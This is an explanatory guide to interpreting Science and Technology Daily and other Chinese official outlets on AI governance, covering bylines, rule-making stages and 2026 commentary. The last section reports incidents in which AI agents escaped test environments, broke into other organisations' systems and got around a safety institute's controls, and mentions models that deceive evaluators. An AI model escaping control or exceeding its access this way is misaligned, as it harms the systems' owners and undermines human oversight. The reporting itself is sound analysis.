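# Science and Technology Daily and Chinese official commentary on AI governance

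## What Science and Technology Daily is and who speaks in it

Science and Technology Daily (科技日报, Keji Ribao), or S&T Daily, is a national newspaper in Beijing under China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). It reports on research, technology companies and science policy, and covers AI in all three areas. Analysts abroad read it for hints of what Chinese officials intend, but its texts come from people and bodies of very different standing. Its website presents a communiqué of the Communist Party's Central Committee in much the same layout as a reporter's feature or a provincial leader's essay, so readers should work out who is speaking before interpreting an article.

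### A ministry's newspaper since 1986

The paper first appeared on 1 January 1986 as China Science and Technology News (中国科技报) and took its present name a year later. Lin Zixin, its founding president and editor-in-chief, described how it began in the 10,000th issue, S&T Daily (科技日报, 2014). Tong Dalin, a veteran newspaperman and then a deputy head of the State Science and Technology Commission (later MOST), saw that the economy, culture and education each had a newspaper and proposed one for science. The State Council, China's cabinet, then set up the paper at vice-ministerial rank.

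In April 1989 students marched to Tiananmen Square to mourn Hu Yaobang, the ousted Party leader. The rest of the Chinese press did not report it, but S&T Daily published a factual account and a photograph on 19 April, according to Jakobson (2012), a study that the journalist Linda Jakobson wrote at Harvard after living through those months in Beijing. Within days, after a heated meeting, younger staff persuaded Lin to print a second report, on the roughly 100,000 students who had gathered around Hu's memorial service. The authorities stopped the paper's distribution by mail, so its journalists carried bundles of the 24 April edition to post offices themselves. The staff of an official paper can evidently defy its supervisors, but this case is weak evidence about the paper today because it happened more than 37 years ago, during a crisis in the top leadership, and the penalty came almost at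 once.

The organisation now has a newspaper, a journal, a website and a mobile app, according to Xinhua's *Xi Congratulates Science and Technology Daily on Its 40th Anniversary* (2026). The Chinese print edition is slim; the issue of 24 January 2024, S&T Daily (科技日报, 2024), had eight pages. The English edition is a separate publication with its own serial number and address for contributions. Its weekend issue of 3–4 January 2026, Science and Technology Daily (2026), was part of its sixth volume. An English article may therefore have no Chinese original, and the Chinese text is a better source for what the paper publishes for officials and scientists in China.

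Xi Jinping's letter for Science and Technology Daily's fortieth anniversary is the clearest recent statement of the paper's job. According to Xinhua, Xi praised the paper for promoting the Party's theories, interpreting science policy, reporting achievements and popularising knowledge. He asked it to tell China's innovation stories well, reflect the voices of people who work in science and technology, and rally support for self-reliance, the official aim of making key technologies at home. Xinhua's account does not mention AI or regulation.

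A letter of this kind is also partly a courtesy. Xi sent one to the English-language China Daily on its own fortieth anniversary, as China Daily's *习近平致信祝贺中国日报创刊40周年 President congratulates media group* (2021) records, and asked it to present China to the world. The difference between the tasks he gave the two papers is more informative than the honour of receiving a letter.

The science minister, Yin Hejun, read the letter aloud at a ceremony on 1 January 2026 and added his own instructions. Science and Technology Daily's *Celebration Held to Mark S&T Daily Milestone* (2026) reports that he urged the staff to raise confidence in innovation across society and to extend the paper's reach and influence. Wu Jing, the paper's president, promised to carry out the spirit of the letter. Given these aims, one would expect the paper to carry good news about Chinese AI whatever officials privately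 think, so its silence about a problem is poor evidence that nobody in government worries about it.

### Who controls it, and where it ranks

Neither the masthead nor the anniversary pages name the body that appoints the paper's president, but there are two clues. Lin described the paper as having vice-ministerial rank, and the president in 2016 signed the thirtieth-anniversary pages as a member of the Party leadership group that runs MOST (S&T Daily (科技日报), 2016). The Party's central personnel department normally handles appointments to posts of vice-ministerial rank, so if the paper has kept its rank, the ministry probably cannot choose the president on its own.

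In the same anniversary pages, the management called the paper the main front of the Party and state for publicity about science. It promised to follow the principle that politicians run newspapers, and to rely on and serve the departments that make and administer science policy.

It is harder to establish how much a supervising body influences its newspaper. In *Cultural Constraints in Digital Adaptation*, Zhao (2025) compared three national energy-industry newspapers in Beijing. All three belong to the state, but Zhao found that each had a distinct culture because the body exercising ownership on the state's behalf pressed its own priorities on the newsroom. MOST is probably no exception, though Zhao did not study S&T Daily. Zhao also found that journalists at all three papers accepted "co-creation" with advertisers as normal, which is a reason to be wary of a glowing feature on an AI company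 in any paper of this type.

S&T Daily answers to the Party's Propaganda Department, which supervises the whole press, as well as to the ministry. Jakobson describes how this supervision worked in the late 1980s. A group of five or six people met weekly, usually on a Monday, and decided which issues the press should cover and which themes commentaries should take up. The department then briefed the editors-in-chief of the main national papers, who briefed their own editors, and by Tuesday the guidance had reached the people running the daily routine. The details may well have changed since, but the paper still answers to both bodies, so a line in S&T Daily might originate with MOST or might be what every paper received that week. The practical way to tell is to compare it with other papers.

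Jakobson is also the best available source on how the outlets rank. Xinhua, the state news agency, and People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, both answered directly to the Central Committee and set the tone for the rest. Xinhua was the authority on news, and People's Daily on editorial opinion. Among Party leaders, Mao Zedong wrote the newspaper's most important editorials himself, and Hu Yaobang gave instructions for its articles on policy and ideology and checked the results.

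That account does not include Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, which ranks high because of what it prints. It published the text of Xi's address to the national science conference of June 2024 under his own name, as *朝着建成科技强国的宏伟目标奋勇前进* (习近平, 2025). S&T Daily ranks below all three. It can have better information than they do on laboratories, research funding and the ministry's own projects, but where its wording on a national question differs from theirs, their wording should prevail.

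### Which bodies decide AI policy

Being close to MOST would matter more if MOST ran Chinese AI policy. It holds only part of it:

- The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body that dates from March 2023, sets strategy for science and technology and coordinates the ministries. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads it.
- MOST drafts guidelines for research, oversees how others carry out research programmes, and has a hand in science ethics and international scientific cooperation.
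- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and the generative AI services that the public uses.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles the AI industry and much of its technical standard-setting.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, looks after economic plans and large investments, including the spread of AI through the economy.

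The reorganisation of March 2023 reduced MOST's responsibilities. The new Party commission took over strategic planning and policy-setting, the industry ministry took over policy for high-technology industry, and the National Natural Science Foundation took over MOST's centre for high-technology research and development. MOST stopped evaluating and managing individual research projects but kept a supervisory role. It also gained a new role as the commission's office, with Yin as the office's director, so it now prepares and follows up decisions that it no longer takes alone.

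S&T Daily is close to the people responsible for ethics review of research. It is much further from decisions about what chatbots may say to the public, because the CAC makes most of those decisions, though the paper's ministry can comment on the rules. The paper is also close to the commission's office, but this rarely shows in print because the commission publishes little.

### Reading the byline

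The source line (来源), under the headline on the website, gives the outlet that supplied the text, and the byline or signature gives the writer. A minister's essay and a junior reporter's feature both have the source line 来源: 科技日报, so readers who stop there, as they often do, can't tell which they are reading. The table lists kinds of text from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of text | What to look for | Whose view it carries |
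|---|---|---|
| Xinhua dispatch or official document | 来源: 新华社, often with a dateline such as 新华社北京10月29日电 | The Party or government body behind the document; in reportage, Xinhua |
| Commentator article | 科技日报评论员 or 本报评论员 in place of a name | The newspaper |
| Interview with an official, or an official's own article | A personal name with a government or Party post | That official, on the business of that post |
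| Staff report | 科技日报记者 or 本报记者, then a name | The reporter and editors, plus each person quoted |
| Expert commentary | A name with a university, institute or company | The writer |
| Summary of foreign news | The international (国际) pages; phrases such as 据…报道, "according to a report by …" | The foreign source, through the paper's selection and translation |

Only the top of this order is documented. Jakobson reports that a newspaper using a Xinhua story might shorten it or write a new headline but would not add to the text or revise it, and that Xinhua and People's Daily gave other media the go-ahead to cover a subject. The rest is a convention that analysts took largely from the study of People's Daily. Neither Science and Technology Daily's 2016 pledge nor Xi's 2026 letter contains a ranking of the paper's articles. The convention is sensible, but it should give way when the facts of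 a case support a different reading.

Reprints are the easiest items to attribute. Xinhua's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), the communiqué of the Central Committee's October 2026 plenum, states that the plenum adopted it on 29 October. S&T Daily posted it the same afternoon. The communiqué has the Central Committee's authority wherever it appears.

Other Xinhua texts need more care. Xinhua's *勇攀高峰，向着科技强国目标坚定迈进* (2026) is a descriptive feature about the science conference of 8 July 2026, at which Xi made six demands. One was to strengthen science ethics and *anquan* governance (加强科技伦理和安全治理), where *anquan* can mean safety or security. The phrases in quotation marks are Xi's, but the description of the lights in the Great Hall is Xinhua's and has no policy weight.

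We can also learn almost nothing about MOST in particular from a reprint. In the same month, China Information News, the newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics, gave front-page space to a long feature on science policy by six Xinhua reporters (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The statistics paper had no special message to send about science, and department papers routinely run this kind of material.

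Commentator articles, such as the one on AI that S&T Daily ran in July 2026, don't name the writer and express the paper's position. Given the weekly guidance on commentary themes that Jakobson describes, their subjects are likely to reflect instructions from above more often than the subjects of news stories do. It is not publicly known whether MOST approves each text before publication, so the articles support the wording "the ministry's newspaper argues" but not "the ministry believes".

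Articles by officials are hard to place in this order. A commentator conventionally ranks above an interview with an official, yet a minister writing about the ministry's own work surely outranks an anonymous editorial writer. In *把握科技革命机遇 深化科技开放合作 携手践行全球科技共同体使命*, Yin (阴和俊, 2026) wrote that technologies such as AI are a "double-edged sword", named data abuse and breaches of privacy as problems, and complained of fragmented global rules. He signed as Party secretary and minister of MOST and left out his post at the central commission's office, which suggests that the article gives the ministry's view. The setting also encouraged talk of openness, since Yin was addressing an innovation forum in Shanghai with South Africa as guest of honour.

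Seniority does not make an official a better source on matters outside his post. Liu (刘宁, 2026) signed *新思想指引科技强国建设新征程丨推动科技创新和产业创新深度融合 提升现代化产业体系对高质量发展的支撑能力* as Party secretary of Henan province and head of its science and technology commission. He is a good source on what Henan is doing with its research money and its companies, but on national AI rules he would be repeating the official line. An interviewee's post matters in the same way, though interviews have an added advantage. The official has probably consented to the published quotations because, according to Jakobson, an official could demand to see the text before it went to print.

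In a staff report, the speaker changes from paragraph to paragraph. Dai (代小佩, 2026), in *中国，全球科技合作的新坐标*, celebrated the growing number of international science organisations with a base in China, by then 140. Some sentences quote a Party decision and the five-year plan, and carry the authority of those documents. Others quote Robbert Dijkgraaf, the new president of the International Science Council, who speaks for neither China nor the paper. The connecting prose is Dai's. The one critical remark, that China still hosts too few such organisations for a scientific power of its size, comes from Zhang Zhibin, a zoologist. Complaints are often printed as quotations from experts, and it would be wrong to treat them as the paper's opinion. The same distinctions apply to an AI-related staff report of October 2026.

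Expert commentary represents only its author's views. Neogi (2026), who contributed a short tribute for the anniversary, lists his chair at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and no official post. An author's affiliation still matters, because a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, MOST's own policy institute, may know what the ministry is drafting, while a professor of photonics probably does not. When the editors print an expert's view, they show that they thought it permissible, which is useful to know on a contested subject like AI legislation, but this does not mean the view has been adopted as policy.

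Summaries of foreign news are the weakest evidence of Chinese views. If S&T Daily relays an American laboratory's warning about losing control of AI systems, the warning expresses the laboratory's view. The paper's editors chose the story and may have added or cut sentences, but a reader can detect those changes only by comparing the summary with the original.

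## Coverage of China's AI plans, ethics rules and draft laws

After identifying the speaker, it helps to check what stage the rule had reached when the article appeared. Before officials publish a draft, scholars can debate whether China needs a rule and what it should contain, and an article can show that debate. While a draft is out for comment, the debate moves to particular clauses, and experts' reservations indicate what is contested. After the rule is adopted, articles mostly explain the final text.

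The Chinese title of a rule usually gives its stage:

- 征求意见稿 ("draft for comment") marks an official text that officials can still change.
- 暂行 ("interim") and 试行 ("trial") mark a rule that officials have adopted but expect to revise. Companies and institutes have to follow it in the meantime.
- 学者建议稿 and 专家建议稿 (a "suggestion draft" by scholars or experts) mark a private proposal with no official standing, even if it has numbered articles and reads like a statute.

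Four S&T Daily articles from 2023 allow a partial test of this scheme. All four come from the English edition, so they show how the paper presented Chinese rules to foreign readers. The Chinese edition may have treated the same rules differently.

### The 2017 development plan

The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, according to the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It is a programme for government and does not regulate companies directly.

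MOST played a central role in drafting the plan. Li Meng, then a vice minister of MOST, described the process the next day at a press briefing transcribed by the State Council Information Office (2017). He said that Xu Kuangdi and other academicians proposed a major national AI programme in July 2016, and the central leadership quickly agreed. MOST, the planning agency and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan under Vice Premier Liu Yandong, with several hundred experts taking part, including some from companies. MOST kept the lead afterwards, and in September 2017 the State Council set up an office under the ministry to carry out the plan, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

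Articles from the year between the academicians' proposal and the plan's release are therefore the most useful. One written in early 2017 by one of those several hundred experts might show what the drafters were considering, while an article by the same expert in August 2017 would probably explain a decision already made.

Repeated searches found no S&T Daily article on the plan from any stage. MOST's newspaper probably did cover the ministry's largest AI document, but articles that old are hard to find online. We therefore can't judge from this case how close the paper was to the drafters.

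### The 2019 principles and 2021 norms

An expert committee that advises MOST then issued two short ethical documents. Its 2019 principles, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), are meant to coordinate AI development with AI governance and to keep AI safe or secure (*anquan*) and reliable.

The committee's Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence came out on 25 September 2021. MOST's notice of the norms (2021) lists six basic requirements: human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, responsibility, and ethical literacy. Another 18 requirements apply to people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The norms contain no means of enforcement and no penalties, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in its introduction to *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*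 (2021).

The three stages are hard to separate because each document builds on the last. The committee wrote the norms to carry out the 2017 plan and add detail to the 2019 principles. A 2020 article explaining the principles would have appeared after they were adopted but before the norms were. If its author sat on the committee, the parts that went beyond the principles would be the most interesting.

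The norms also suggest that a MOST text can influence the leadership's language, although the evidence is ambiguous. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers them soft law from a single ministry that did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. But in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), he also notes that the 2021 norms called for AI to remain always under human control, and that Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 used nearly the same words. Xi's drafters did not necessarily take the phrase from the committee, since Chinese leaders had been asking for "controllable" AI for years, apparently with national security in mind.

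A quick search finds no S&T Daily article on either document, but this is weak evidence that the paper printed none. If one does turn up, the names in it would be worth checking against the committee's membership. The committee's chair is Xue Lan, an influential scholar of technology policy. If Xue praised the norms in an interview, he would be explaining his own committee's work, so his praise would not count as outside support.

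### Ethics review

The norms gave guidance on conduct. Ethics review adds a requirement that a committee examine certain research before it goes ahead. Trial measures from 2023 set out the general review system for science and technology, including some AI work.

Rules written specifically for AI came later. CSET translated a draft, also labelled as a trial, that refers to the 2023 measures, an earlier policy opinion on science ethics and the law on scientific and technological progress as amended in 2021. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in its notice *China issues guideline on ethics review for artificial intelligence* that the industry ministry and other departments have since issued a guideline on AI ethics review. It covers the assessment of AI systems before and during their use, with attention to human well-being, fairness and reliability. The guideline is probably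 the finished version of the draft that CSET translated, but it remains a trial, so officials may well revise it.

CADE's notice names the industry ministry but not the other issuing departments. A reader who assumes that MOST handles all science ethics could easily give too much weight to an S&T Daily article on AI ethics review. The guideline's signatures are worth checking before treating such an article as the view of a ministry that wrote the guideline.

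Ethics review would also be the best subject for testing how close the paper is to MOST, because the ministry has worked on it for years and the rules affect the scientists who read the paper. The test would best start with the Chinese edition's articles from before the 2023 measures.

### ChatGPT and the generative AI measures

The CAC led work on the 2023 generative AI rules, and MOST played a secondary role. S&T Daily's English edition published an article at each of the three stages.

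| Date in 2023 | Rule-making | S&T Daily article |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | No draft yet | Opinion piece on ChatGPT's risks |
| 11 April | The CAC publishes a draft of 21 articles | |
| 27 April | Consultation under way | Report quoting five experts |
| 10 May | Deadline for comments | |
| 23 May | A CAC meeting approves the measures | |
| 13 July | The CAC and six other bodies publish them | |
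| 15 August | The measures take effect | |
| 30 August | | Article quoting two experts in praise of them |

In February, Tang (2023) warned in *AI Chatbot* of confident errors, disinformation, bias, leaks of personal data and plagiarism. Tang took almost all of this from American sources, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft and a Stanford professor, and quoted no Chinese officials or scholars. Tang ended by advising companies, governments and legislators to consider the risks and put data protection in place.

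Less than seven weeks later, the CAC published its draft. Tang had anticipated several of its technical concerns, including false information and discrimination. But the draft's first requirement on content, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), was that AI output reflect "Socialist Core Values" and contain nothing that subverts state power or harms national unity. Tang had not discussed political content, which was the CAC's main concern.

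The science minister's remarks were a better guide to MOST's thinking at this stage. In *For the Chinese government, ChatGPT may be an advance*, Chen reported for the South China Morning Post that the minister described ChatGPT as both a technical advance and an ethical problem. The minister said China had adopted measures on AI ethics, but gave no details, and added that his ministry would continue to support AI as an emerging industry.

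The consultation ran from 11 April to 10 May, as Cao (2023), in *Cyber watchdog opens generative AI draft regulation to public opinions*, reported. S&T Daily's contribution appeared just past the halfway point. For Li (2023), in *Setting Guardrails for Generative AI*, the paper interviewed five people, none of them officials:

- Rao Gaoqi, a language-technology researcher at Beijing Language and Culture University, called the draft pioneering in the way it drew boundaries and assigned responsibilities. He thought that defining the limits of intellectual property would test regulators.
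- Xiao Youdan, of a policy institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discussed the clause requiring providers to ensure that AI output is true and accurate. In Xiao's reading, the part that matters is the duty to take measures against false content.
- Teng Rui, who teaches law at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, wanted the new rules to fit with existing laws. Teng accepted that companies would have to spend more on compliance.
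- Shi Xiaonan, a partner at a law firm, asked regulators to consider whether they could enforce the rules, given that AI systems are black boxes.
- Tian Jingqiao, a cybersecurity lawyer, preferred the draft to Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, but said that its effects remained to be seen and that some provisions needed more detail.

Everyone supported regulation, and Li stressed the agreement, but their qualifications showed disagreement. Xiao politely said, in effect, that no provider could guarantee true output and that officials should not read the clause literally. Li also mentioned worries about compliance costs without attributing them to anyone.

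We can compare these reservations with the final text to see how well they predicted it. Kawashima's *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025) describes the April draft as extremely controlling, with rules reaching from development to the finished service, and the July measures as an abrupt turn towards innovation. In *平衡与发展*, Duan, Cai and Jin (段志超、蔡克蒙、金今, 2023), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, compare the two texts, starting with their scope. The final measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research, development and internal use. The lawyers say this change followed public comments and greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model.

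So Li's interviewees were right that compliance costs were contentious. But none of them raised the exemption for research, at least in the published article. This is surprising in a newspaper for scientists, since their ministry, MOST, had an obvious interest in protecting laboratories from the CAC's rules. If MOST was pressing for the exemption that spring, it did not use this article to do so. The English edition would have been an odd place to lobby another Chinese agency, though, and coverage in the Chinese edition could be quite different.

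Commentary on a draft rule can also appear after regulators have approved the final version. According to the official text of the measures (2023), the CAC approved them at a meeting on 23 May, only 13 days after comments closed, but the public did not see them until July. An expert who criticised the April draft in June would have seemed to be joining a live debate, although the main decision had probably been made. Outsiders could not have known this at the time. When reading older coverage, it helps to check the approval date, which Chinese regulators often print above the first article of a rule.

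The tone had changed by 30 August, when *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance* (Gong, 2023) quoted two scholars who favoured China's approach. Yin Ximing, an assistant professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, contrasted this "inclusive and prudential" approach with Western rules built on punishment or risk grading, though he acknowledged that China grades services too. He argued that a registration system leaves companies free to innovate as long as they uphold trust and safety, and suits a technology that changes faster than the administration can. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University saw a more flexible style of regulation. Gong also cited praise from CNN and Paul Scharre, an American analyst, for how quickly China had acted.

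The article does not mention that the CAC had retreated from a much stricter draft, and it drops the worries about enforcement and cost, some of which may have been settled. Yin's claim that regulators do not restrict innovation fits the exempted research well, but it is less convincing for public chatbots, which the measures were written to control. The article shows how the paper wanted foreigners to understand the measures, but the text of the measures is a much better source on what companies must do.

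### A national AI law

A general AI law would rank above departmental rules such as the CAC's. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, available in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). S&T Daily covered the subject on 26 October, eight days after Xi's governance initiative. In *Progress in AI Legislation*, Gong (2023) interviewed Gao Shaolin, a consultant to the China Law Society's legislation association and to a legal AI centre at Peking University.

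Gong asked how far China had got, given the American blueprint for an AI bill of rights and the European Parliament's vote on its AI Act. Gao replied that China already had much of what it needed in its laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information, competition and e-commerce, and in the rules of individual departments. While the technology was young, Gao said, China would deal with prominent problems one at a time "instead of rushing to comprehensively enact AI legislation", and local legislation would provide experience for a national law. Gao wanted any law to treat innovation as its primary principle, and called safety the bottom line.

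The interview came before a draft, and Gao was taking a side. He did not mention the model law, though it had been public for two months. He held no government post, so his "China will" is best read as an informed opinion about where policy was going.

Gao's forecast has held up well, as officials have continued to add AI provisions to other laws. When the legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it inserted an article promising support for AI research, better ethics guidelines and closer monitoring of risks. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, said the article placed no new binding duties on developers and was a sign that China preferred to amend existing laws rather than pass a separate AI law. But predictions that a government will go on as before are often right, so this success doesn't show that Gao or the paper had inside knowledge.

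Official wording has since moved towards a broader law. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (Cao, 2026) reported that the Central Committee's recommendations for the 2026–30 plan, adopted in October 2025, called for better AI laws and regulations. Two legislative plans followed on 11 May 2026, and *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (Chen Lei 陈磊, 2026), in Legal Daily, quoted both. The State Council intends to speed up "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) for the healthy development of AI. Its plan also calls for faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, network security and supply-chain security, so work on narrower rules is meant to continue alongside the broader law. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which would have to pass a law, was more cautious. It asked the bodies concerned to continue research and drafting, and will schedule a review as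 circumstances permit (视情安排审议). The quoted passages give no deadline and do not use the name "AI Law".

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that China should make rules field by field and pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. Gao had told S&T Daily something similar almost three years earlier, so the argument about timing continued after the May plans.

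Scholars have meanwhile kept writing their own draft AI laws. One draft, translated by CSET as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang and Yang), would allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases, and sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. The group that wrote it included Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law. In October 2026 four institutes at Zhejiang University released version 1.0 of another draft. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), it addresses training on illustrators' work without permission, liability for a chatbot's mistakes and help for victims of face-swapped videos. Scholars whom Caixin interviewed said it also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch.

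Judging by these plans, the law is still being drafted in late 2026, so a new S&T Daily article about it should be read as part of a debate. It helps to check whether the expert in the article wrote one of the competing drafts. Zhou Hui, who led the Academy of Social Sciences' draft, and Zhang would both be advocates as well as commentators. A simple search finds only one S&T Daily article on the law, Gao's interview, but the paper may have printed others since 2023.

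### Closeness to MOST and to the CAC

One would expect S&T Daily to be best informed about documents that MOST wrote, such as the 2017 plan, and less informed about those the CAC wrote. The 2023 articles fit the second expectation. Across its April and August reports, the paper interviewed seven people about the CAC's measures, and none worked for the CAC or MOST. The articles contain nothing about the drafting that an outsider could not have worked out from the published text, even though MOST was one of the six bodies that agreed to the measures and its minister signed them.

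The first half remains untested because there are no articles on MOST's own documents to compare with these. The English edition may rely on outside experts regardless of which agency wrote the rule, in which case the CAC's role would not explain that reliance. A fair test would check Chinese-language articles from the year before the 2017 plan or the 2021 norms for details that became public only with the final text. Until then, an S&T Daily article on a MOST rule deserves a closer reading than one on a CAC rule, but readers should give more weight to the byline than to the subject.

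## Commentary on AI safety, international governance and US chip controls

The next step is to compare the article with other official outlets' coverage of the same subject. Chinese official texts share so much wording that we learn little from one phrase in one article, and more from what the writer added, toned down or left out. An omission is most significant when the writer had clearly seen the missing sentence, as in a commentary on a published speech, and least significant when the article was about something else.

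### The July 2026 commentator article

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech that Xinhua published in full as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (习近平, 2026). S&T Daily published a commentator article the next morning, *让人工智能更好服务全球发展、增进人类福祉* (科技日报, 2026), and the speech is the natural text to compare it with.

Most of the article comes from the speech. The commentator borrows Xi's opening history of steam, electricity and the internet, his remark that AI innovation has entered an "unprecedentedly active" period, and the classical saying near the end. The commentator also repeats, word for word, Xi's four questions to the audience: how people should live with machines that begin to think, how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up, and how everyone can benefit as gaps widen.

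The policies are mostly Xi's too:

- the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023
- a plan to help other countries build AI capacity, and a UN General Assembly resolution on the same subject
- the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai
- 5,000 training places for people from developing countries
- AI application centres for six groupings, among them ASEAN, the African Union and BRICS

The commentator added China's open-source models to this list and dropped Xi's promise to bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries, but neither change looks important.

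The commentator said less about risk than Xi did. In his second point, Xi asked countries to build systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent misuse, and to keep AI always under human control. Near the end he added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve. The commentator kept only the heading of the second point, on risk awareness and keeping AI safe and controllable, and named no specific danger. The commentator also dropped Xi's objection to stretching the idea of national security in AI, and kept a milder call to give up zero-sum thinking. The only substantive addition on governance is a UN scientific panel's report of 1 July, which the commentator summed up as recognising AI's huge potential benefits and urging countries to act soon.

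The S&T Daily commentator cut all four of Xi's points down to their headings, which removed his remarks on cultural diversity as well as those on losing control of AI. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the paper worries less than Xi about loss of control. The article presents China as a provider of help to other countries, and a list of dangers would not have served that purpose. Less than an hour later, the paper's website posted a forum report that described many specific dangers.

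### The Initiative and the Organization

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a non-binding statement of principles. It calls for human control of AI, equal rights to develop the technology, and testing based on levels of risk. It opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain and supports a governing institution under the UN.

In the 2026 speech, Xi presents the Initiative as the first step towards the General Assembly resolution, the capacity-building plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed about a year earlier. He calls the organisation a response to the Global South and a milestone in the history of AI, but neither he nor the commentator describes its members, budget or powers. An article that only celebrates its arrival in Shanghai is therefore poor evidence of what it will do.

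Official writers also disagree somewhat about what the two are for. Meng Fanzhe (孟繁哲, 2026) wrote in the People's Daily article *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* that an important aim of both was to promote safety through openness and to pool efforts. The S&T Daily commentator put them among policies for sharing AI's benefits. The training places and application centres that Xi announced fit the commentator's description better. Meng wrote on 6 August, after an accident at OpenAI had focused discussion on safety, which may explain the difference.

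### Hu Dingkun's report on the OpenAI incidents

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused training of its latest models after another breach in September. On 1 October S&T Daily published a staff report whose headline asks whether AI development needs to slow down, *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (胡定坤, 2026) by Hu Dingkun. Hu treats slowing down and new regulation as separate questions and quotes people on both sides of each:

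| Question | In favour | Against or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down? | More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, in an open letter; Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, with support from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman | Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia; the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun |
| Regulate now? | The same open letter; Amodei; a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations | Huang; Ng; David Sacks, a technology adviser to the US president; an American think tank |

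Hu also reports that an Anthropic safety researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, but thinks today's models pose little risk. The selection is fair to both sides. Nearly everyone Hu names works in the United States. The clearest exception is Hassabis, who is British. Hu mentions no Chinese scholar, company or official.

Hu Dingkun ends by suggesting that neglecting safety and paying too much attention to it both seem unwise, and that the question needs careful discussion. This ending leaves both debates unsettled, but its neutrality doesn't indicate disagreement with policy, because it is close to the official formula of giving equal weight to development and *anquan*, which Xi used in July.

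The report's place on the website partly explains its choice of sources. A near-identical version appears in the international channel, in a column on foreign news. One subheading in that version attributes attacks on US government websites to OpenAI's agents, while the same subheading in the general version does not say who was responsible. Both versions name OpenAI in the first sentence, so the omission does little to soften the report. People's Daily Online reposted the report the same day, crediting S&T Daily. The repost brought it more readers, but it is still one reporter's article.

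### What other outlets told their readers

Four days earlier, China Central Television had interviewed three Chinese experts for *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (央视新闻, 2026). One of them, Zeng Yi of Renmin University, said that the agents had meant no harm but had solved their problem by unacceptable means, and that this was the real risk of AI. Hu or Hu's editors could also have found someone to comment on what the incidents meant for China.

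Hu also left out a Chinese incident. In August, a model from Moonshot got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Hu's headline refers to frequent loss-of-control incidents, but every incident in the article involves an American company. This omission is more significant than the missing experts because a reader who saw only S&T Daily would think loss of control was an American problem. However, the article was about an American debate, and we can't tell whether Hu knew of the Moonshot case.

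Hu also leaves out China's own rules. Reuters dates official concern to September 2024, when a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance first described AI that might copy itself and compete with people for control. The CAC's 2025 version made preventing loss of control a principle, and in May 2026 the regulator and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents. A third version of the framework was out by 20 September 2026. Writing in the financial outlet Yicai that day, Zheng Youde (郑友德, 2026) said in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* that it covered models that deceive their evaluators or break out of isolation. Hu's subheading, that the need for regulation is still under discussion, should therefore not be read as a description of China.

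Other outlets were quicker to blame the United States. On 24 July Qiushi's website published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), an article signed Zhong Yan about the Hugging Face intrusion. Zhong quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will get completely out of control, and gives LeCun's objections. Unlike Hu, Zhong then takes a position, arguing that loss of control is increasingly seen as a real risk and that the American preference for leaving AI to the market makes it more likely. Zhong offers the intrusion as proof, but it is weak proof because one company's failed test can't show that national policy caused the failure. The Moonshot incident a month later also involved a developer from a country with much more regulation. Zhong criticises the European Union too, for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation.

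Zhong repeats Xi's passage on human control almost in full, which the S&T Daily commentator had not done. But the two articles are hard to compare directly because Zhong was writing about an accident and the commentator about a diplomatic speech.

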